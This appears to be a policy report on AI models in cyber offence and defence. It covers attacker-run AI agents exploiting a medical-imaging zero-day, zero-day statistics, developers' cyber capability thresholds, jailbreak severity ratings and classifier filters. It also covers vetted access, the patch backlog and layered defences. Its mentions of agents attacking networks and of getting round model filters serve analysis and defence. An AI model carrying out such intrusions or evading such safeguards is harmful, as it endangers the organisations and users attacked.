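At the second university, the human operator did step in for one session, giving the agents a connection into its network and telling them to go after other machines there. So a person still chose the victims in this campaign and directed part of the later work. A security team should also notice 30,000 failed logins, so the agents' persistence may be due as much to weak monitoring at the university as to their skill.

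Greig reports that the maintainers fixed the bug after Amazon contacted them, but The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) notes that no patched release existed yet. Constantin's *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

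Zorz counts Amazon as the fourth security company in about two months to document attackers using the Cairn framework. One of the others, Gambit Security, described a criminal group that used it to break into online retailers.

### Zero-days per year

A few cases can show that something is possible, but we need totals to show that it is common. Google counted 100 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

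Charrier and colleagues can count only the zero-days whose use someone later detected and disclosed. Most routers and firewalls can't run the software that monitors ordinary computers for suspicious behaviour, so they think their count of 14 zero-days in such devices is probably too low. They found fewer zero-days in browsers than in earlier years, and attribute this partly to better-protected browsers and partly to attackers becoming better at hiding.

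The totals also count flaws rather than attacks. An exploit chain with three flaws adds three to the total even if the attacker used it on a single phone, while a flaw that a gang exploits at a thousand companies adds only one.

Google's September trend study found that the monthly average rose from 8 in 2025 to 11 in 2026. That rate would give about 132 for the full year, well above the record of 100, so the increase is larger than *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) suggests by calling it marginal.

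Much of the increase comes from one month, however. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that August had 22 exploited zero-days. The other seven months averaged about 9.4. Twenty-two is too many to be ordinary variation if zero-days turn up independently, but they often turn up together, as the two PaperCut flaws did. August could be the start of a real rise or just a bad month.

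### The share of flaws that attackers exploit

The number of published flaws has grown much faster. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), and another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. The share of published flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

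Because the total number of published flaws has doubled, a stable share means that about twice as many are exploited. If the share was 1.4% in both years, the number of exploited flaws rose from about 670 to about 1,400. Other sources show a smaller increase. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, compared published flaws with additions to CISA's list.

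| Source | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Talos | Up 105% in a year | Up 37% |
| Google | Up 113% from January to August 2026 | Up 71% on the 2025 monthly average |
| VulnCheck | More than doubled since 2025 | More than doubled, if the share was 1.4% in both years |

The sources also disagree about the share of flaws that are exploited. *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* (Antipov, 2026) gives Google's figure as about 0.23%, or one flaw in 431, which is a sixth of VulnCheck's 1.4%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, while VulnCheck's percentage works out to about 1,400 in ten and a half months. The longer period explains only a little of this difference. VulnCheck must be counting many cases that Google did not know about or did not accept, so any percentage quoted should be attributed to its source.

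Either percentage can also fall without attackers doing anything differently. Some open-source projects now assign numbers to their flaws automatically, so the total includes many minor ones. About 5,000 of the entries from January to August mention the Linux kernel, and Google found no exploited zero-day among them. Microsoft's monthly updates have also grown, from an average of about 100 flaws before June 2026 to 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws, so the number exploited did not rise tenfold with the number fixed. Some of the newer flaws may still turn up in attacks, because exploitation can take time to begin and longer to detect.

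In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 1% of AI-discovered flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). That figure doesn't measure how often attackers exploit the flaws their own models find. Researchers usually say when AI found a flaw, but attackers keep quiet, so almost all the flaws on a list of AI-discovered flaws are ones that defenders found and reported.

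In Google's trend study, half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 39% of the AI-discovered flaws as low risk, compared with 69% of the others, so the additional flaws are not all trivial. Google thinks the difference is largely because researchers usually point their agents at critical software, and it warns that public records leave out many of the flaws that AI found. It describes the confirmed exploitation of AI-discovered flaws, such as the one in BeyondTrust's software, as an early indicator and not yet a trend.

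### Has discovery stopped being the bottleneck?

If finding flaws used to hold attackers back and no longer does, they should exploit many more zero-days, until exploit writing or some later stage limits them instead. Zero-days should also make up a larger share of the flaws they exploit, because waiting for a patch to reveal a flaw would save them less work. They should use zero-days against ordinary victims too, and quickly replace any that defenders notice. Groups that could never afford zero-days should start using them.

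The totals to August 2026 don't show the first two changes clearly. Exploited zero-days rose by a little over a third, mostly because of one month, while the number of flaws that defenders found and published doubled. The share of zero-days among exploited flaws fell from about 76% in 2025 to 61%. This is roughly what we would expect if models had made exploits easier to write but new flaws were still harder for attackers to get than patches. According to Greig, Google attributes the growth in exploitation to attackers quickly turning serious flaws into weapons "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

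Some evidence supports the other two changes, but it comes from individual cases. The Cairn operator used a new flaw against universities, and the criminals in May planned to use theirs on many victims at once. But criminals also used zero-days before. Charrier and colleagues attributed nine of the 90 zero-days in 2025, and ten in 2023, to groups that were probably after money. A yearly count clearly above ten would be stronger evidence of a change.

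Attackers' use of zero-days could also have grown more than the number of known zero-days, because investigators detect only a share of those used. If attackers had doubled their use while the share detected fell by about a third, for example from 50% to 34%, the known number would still have risen only from 8 to 11 a month. Investigators who are busy with twice as many published flaws might well miss more. But they also have better tools, and if they now detect a larger share, the true rise is smaller than the rise in known zero-days. Time-to-exploit doesn't settle the matter either, since it measures when attackers first used a flaw, not how they found it.

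Another, simpler explanation for the nearly flat total is that most attackers could already get in with stolen passwords or old flaws, so finding new flaws was never what limited them. Defenders may also reduce the total by finding and removing flaws before attackers find them.

Reports of attacks also come out late. The Cairn campaign began on 8 September, but Amazon didn't describe it until 20 November, seven weeks after Google published its trend study with data up to August. The models that did best in the discovery and exploitation tests appeared in September or later, so these totals can include almost none of their effect. If the monthly count stays near August's 22 for the last months of 2026, that would be the first sign in the totals, rather than in single cases, that attackers now find new flaws much more easily.

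## Deciding on release, access and patching

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can see its effect on real attacks, so they rely mainly on tests. Most leading developers set thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which they must add safeguards or delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to start from detailed attack scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws and the kill-chain stages, and to look for bottlenecks that a model could ease. The published thresholds for cyberattacks are much less specific than those scenarios.

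### Three developers' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. The company does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. High covers help with tasks from complex intrusions to zero-day exploits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

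OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and write working zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a goal.

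Google DeepMind's models fall under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which has one cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google also tracks a lower level of risk for chemical and biological weapons, but not for cyberattacks.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one AI systems that might sabotage their users, and one automated research. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) points out that cyberattacks nevertheless drove more of the changes in Anthropic's August risk report than any other subject. Anthropic sorts models into tiers for cyber offence in a separate framework, which it published to comply with a California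 law.

| Threshold | Stages it refers to | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Exploit writing and intrusion | Reduce the risks before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finding and exploiting zero-days, or the whole attack | Add safeguards during development |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Any stage | Make a case for safety before outside release |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | None | – |

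OpenAI's Critical level doesn't cover the ability to exploit n-days on its own. A model that turned every new patch into an exploit within an hour would help attackers a great deal, but it would not be Critical unless it could also find zero-days or carry out whole attacks. Google's threshold does cover n-days, and it is based on uplift, which is closer to what matters. But Google doesn't define how much harm is severe, so an outsider can't easily check whether a model has reached the threshold.

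OpenAI's models moved quickly through the company's cybersecurity risk levels. In December 2025, the company was planning as if each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its first High model followed in February 2026. On 7 August, after testing Astra for a few days, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training.

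"Cannot rule out" is a lower bar than proof, but it is sensible when models score near the maximum on many tests. Later results are mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra completed every run on AISI's Zero Energy network, though nobody was defending the network, while GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges. OpenAI introduced Astra to the public in September. A company may therefore still release a model that reaches a threshold, but it has to do more first.

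### General release, vetted access and holding back

With a general release, anyone can use the model, and the developer tries to block dangerous requests. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, Anthropic does this for Fable 5 with automated classifiers that sort cyber requests into prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The safeguards then allow, monitor or block each request based on its category. A "dual use" request could come from either an attacker or a defender.

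The main argument for general release is that small companies and volunteer programmers get help without having to apply for it. But filters also hinder defenders whose work looks like an attack, such as when they write an exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious. The filters that blocked GPT-5.5 in most ExploitGym tasks would hinder a defender without an exemption.

Anthropic has also drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's filters. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a jailbreak counts as severe only if it gives attackers something not already widely available, or greatly reduces the skill, time or resources they need. A jailbreak that helped find Log4Shell would have been severe before that flaw became public, but wouldn't be now because ordinary scanners can find it. Because the scale rates jailbreaks by the uplift they give attackers,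 the same jailbreak becomes less severe whenever a rival releases a similar model with weaker filters.

Vetted access gives selected defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began on 7 April, giving partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation access to the model Mythos Preview. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In October it moved Glasswing's members into an expanded programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

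OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* reports that OpenAI was piloting it in February 2026, when the company announced its first model with a High cybersecurity rating.

Mosk's comparison of technology firms is good evidence that early access helps those who get it. But companies outside the programme have to wait, and attackers who can no longer find easy flaws in the partners' software may look for them in those companies' products. The Cairn agents got into a university through a little-known program for medical images, so securing the most important software first still leaves attackers with other ways in.

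A developer can also hold a model back from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. According to Techzine, Anthropic said in April that no company had safeguards good enough to release such models broadly. Holding a model back gives the developer time to build those safeguards. But if the developer shares the model with nobody, defenders can't use it either, and the flaws they would have found with it remain until someone else finds them.

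Rival models limit how long these measures can work. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and GLM-5.3 has already exploited as many ExploitGym flaws as GPT-5.5. A developer that holds a model back therefore probably gains months rather than years.

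Theft could shorten the delay further. Google acknowledges that states might want to steal a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but recommends only moderately strong protection for its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Google argues that defenders could respond to a theft with automated defences and that stronger security would slow innovation. This argument is reasonable only if defenders can fix flaws about as fast as attackers find them.

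Google also considers rivals when it decides on a release, reasoning that one more model adds little risk if similar ones are already public and have few safeguards. Anthropic similarly argues against pausing alone because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Both arguments have some merit, but they can justify a series of releases that together raise the total risk. If three companies have equally good models, the second and third to release can each truthfully say that they are adding little risk, and the first may have gone ahead because it expected the others to follow.

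### The long-run case for defenders

Anthropic hopes that models will eventually give defenders a lasting advantage. Fuzzers are an encouraging precedent because, although attackers could use them too, services such as OSS-Fuzz now find many bugs in open-source projects before attackers can exploit them. A program's owner can also search it before release, knows what the code is supposed to do, and can protect every user with one fix.

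A simple model shows how large this advantage could be. Suppose a new program has 100 flaws and a thorough search finds each with probability p. An attacker expects to find 100p of them. If the owner has already run an equally good search and fixed a fraction f of the flaws found, the attacker expects to find 100p(1 – fp). The table gives the results when the owner fixes every flaw found and when the owner fixes only one in eight.

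| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Attacker finds, with no search by the owner | Owner fixes everything found | Owner fixes one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 87 |

When owners fix everything they find, better models help attackers until p reaches 50%, then leave them with fewer and fewer flaws. This supports the optimistic view. The calculation assumes that the owner's and the attacker's searches miss flaws independently. Two searches with the same model would probably miss many of the same flaws, leaving the attacker with even fewer. But an attacker who gets a better model after the program's release would find more, so it helps if owners get each new model first.

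The table also supports the main objection, that an attacker may need only one working flaw while the owner has to remove nearly all of them. Even if a search finds 90% of the flaws and the owner fixes every one it finds, the attacker expects to find nine. Most importantly, the advantage almost disappears in the last column. If owners find flaws much faster than they fix them, better searching does little to protect anyone.

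### The patch backlog

Anthropic's open-source project had achieved a fix rate of about one in eight by November. When the company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were unpatched, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. As of May, maintainers had patched 97, The Next Web reports. The table shows the status of Anthropic's findings on 2 November.

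| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the findings reported to them, or 1.7% of all the candidates. The 12% is the fairer measure of the maintainers' work, since they can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. It probably understates how many they will eventually fix, because many of the reports were recent. The 1.7% is closer to the share of flaws that the whole process has fixed, although many candidates are duplicates and some aren't real flaws.

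Much of the delay occurs before a maintainer receives a report. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through a firm. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without the same check. It says that it and its partners lack the capacity to report everything they have confirmed.

VulnCheck's November review has a much lower figure for fixes. It counted 217 findings marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only 15 of the fixes were new since early September, and VulnCheck called the result "a staggering failure".

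VulnCheck took its count from Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 comes from the company's dashboard. The ledger gives a finding's details only after its disclosure period ends, and that delay may explain much of the difference between the two counts. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck's September review (Garrity, 2026), noted that the dashboard then showed 421 patches. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched 208 more findings in about two months, so fixing had not stalled. But Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates in the same period, so VulnCheck is right that the gap is growing.

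By 11 November, Anthropic had not replied to a request for comment on the review (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). A month earlier, it had launched a scanner that sends unreviewed reports to open-source projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). These projects no longer have to wait for Anthropic's reviewers, but their maintainers, who are often volunteers, must reject the false reports themselves, as curl's maintainers had to.

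Poor severity ratings make the backlog harder to work through. Garrity found that, among the findings both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. A maintainer who gets fifty reports, nearly all marked urgent, still has to work out which to fix first.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the open-source figures exclude fixes that Glasswing's partners make to their own products. Participants had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic reported in May that one Palo Alto Networks release had over five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patching. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes'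 *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Companies that pay engineers to work on their own code can fix flaws in large numbers, but open-source projects often can't. Anthropic has donated $4 million to help them, much less than the $100 million in credits, though maintainers can use models to write fixes as well as to find flaws.

A fix protects a computer only once someone installs it. Microsoft combines many fixes into each update, so customers didn't have to install its 1,415 October fixes one by one. But with more fixes, IT teams have more changes to test before they can trust the update, and attackers have more fixes to study. Mythos Preview turned some Windows patches into exploits within hours, so a larger number of fixes can leave customers who are slow to install them worse off.

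Developers of AI models must also decide how long to keep a flaw secret. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details once there is a patch or a deadline has passed. Anthropic's usual deadline is 90 days, with a possible 14-day extension, according to VulnCheck. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to cut the deadline for high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days in January 2027.

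A shorter deadline would reduce the time in which others may find the same flaw while it is still secret. Others do find the same flaws, since maintainers had already patched 18 of the findings in Anthropic's ledger before receiving its report. But if a maintainer can't write a patch in 30 days, publishing the details would tell attackers about a flaw with no patch. With seven in eight reported flaws unpatched, this could happen often unless Anthropic grants exceptions or helps to write the patches.

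For now, the optimistic argument is strongest for software whose owner searches it for flaws before release and updates it automatically. It is much weaker for volunteer projects, and for medical devices and industrial systems that people rarely update. A model developer that gives defenders a head start of a few months should therefore judge the head start by how many flaws defenders fix and how many users install the fixes in that time.

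### Defences for each stage

Some defences work even against flaws that nobody has found. Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, prevent most overflows and similar errors. They don't prevent logic flaws like the one that let criminals bypass two-factor authentication, and rewriting old programs takes years. Standard mitigations are quicker to add to existing code, and they stopped most of the exploits that models wrote in ExploitGym. Developers can at least check that none is missing, as the canary was in FreeBSD's file server.

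Installing patches sooner is the most useful change against n-days. Even an automatic service such as Windows Autopatch is slower than a model that writes an exploit within hours. But installing everything at once is risky and often impossible, so it makes sense to start with programs that outsiders can reach and with flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Software makers such as Mozilla can help by releasing updates sooner after the fixes appear in their public code.

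Owners can make exploits harder to deliver by taking programs off the open internet. The PaperCut attacker, for example, found victims through a service that lists reachable servers. Reducing exposure works against both zero-days and n-days, because a better exploit doesn't help an attacker who can't reach the program. But it can't protect a public website or a program that has to open files from strangers.

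Once an attacker is inside, detection and network separation matter most. Separation divides a network so that someone who controls one machine can't easily reach the others. A print server, for instance, doesn't need to store an administrator's password or connect to a patient database. Because the PaperCut agents took over one school's network in seven minutes, the system also has to isolate a suspicious machine without waiting for a person to read an alert.

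These defences are more effective together, even if each is imperfect. If reduced exposure, mitigations and separation each independently halve an attacker's chance of success, the attacker succeeds one-eighth as often. An agent can regain some of that lost success by trying repeatedly, so detection is valuable because it limits the number of tries. How much it limits them is still uncertain, because AISI ran its network tests without active defenders.
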